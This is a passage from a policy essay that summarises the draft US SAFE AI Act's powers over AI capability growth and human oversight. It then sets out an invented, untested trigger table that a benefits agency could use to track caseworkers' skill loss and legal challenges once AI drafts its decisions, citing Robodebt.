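The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The center could also require a specified level of human oversight, which might in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But officials could choose whether to use these powers, and the article's description of the act mentions no level of capability at which they must. On 4 December 2026 the act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

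Triggers of this kind give the most lead time but are only indirectly linked to the outcome. A benefits agency could replace its last experienced caseworkers with a model that has been on sale for years, without exceeding a speed limit or noticeably changing an unemployment figure.

### A specimen trigger table for benefit decisions

A benefits agency could instead tie its responses to its own ability to decide claims. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Nobody has tested the scheme, and a real agency would have to set its own levels.

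| Indicator | Baseline | Level 1 and response | Level 2 and response | Owner | Standing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 100 planted errors a quarter that caseworkers catch | 85%, the average for the year before AI began drafting decisions | Below 75%: give each caseworker half as many drafts to check | Below 60%: people decide every refusal without seeing the AI's draft | National auditor plants the errors; head of the agency responds | Above 80% for four quarters |
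| Correct decisions in the second week of a yearly drill without AI | Normal weekly output in the year before AI | Below 70%: caseworkers decide one claim in five without AI | Below 55%: use reserved money to hire and train caseworkers | National auditor runs the drill; finance ministry releases the money | Above 75% in two drills running |
| Tribunal rulings that a method of deciding claims is unlawful | None | One ruling: appeal, or publish legal advice within 30 days | Three rulings: stop using the method | Tribunal reports to parliament; minister responds | A higher court upholds the method |

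The auditor should plant the errors in invented claims, so that no real person loses money. If caseworkers' true catch rate is 85 percent, the chance that they catch fewer than 75 out of 100 planted errors in a quarter is under 1 percent. If their true rate drops to 70 percent, the auditor has about an 84 percent chance of detecting the drop in the first quarter. With only 20 planted errors, the result would be far noisier, so a small agency might have to combine several quarters.

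For the drill, suppose the agency must keep 40 percent of its output to pay the most urgent claims, loses 5 points a year, and needs two years to hire and train people. It would lose 10 points in those two years, so with a margin of 5 points, level 2 is 40 + 10 + 5 = 55. At that pace, the agency reaches level 1 three years before level 2, when giving caseworkers more practice may still be enough.

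The third row is based on Australia's Robodebt scheme. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The welfare authorities did not appeal against this or similar rulings, and the government kept relying on averaged income for more than two years. If the table's rules had applied, the authorities would have had to defend the method in public or in a higher court after the first ruling.

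In each row of the table, the owner who measures is separate from the one who has to respond, because an agency that tests itself can make the test easier. In the first two rows, standing down also requires a better result than the one that triggered the alarm. If the alarm started and stopped at 75 percent, a caseworker team with results close to that figure could have its workload halved and doubled every few months. Extended Benefits has a similar safeguard. Once the extra weeks begin in a state, they stay available for at least 13 weeks, and once they end, they cannot return for another 13. A benefits agency would need longer periods, since a newly hired caseworker may take a year to become good at the job.
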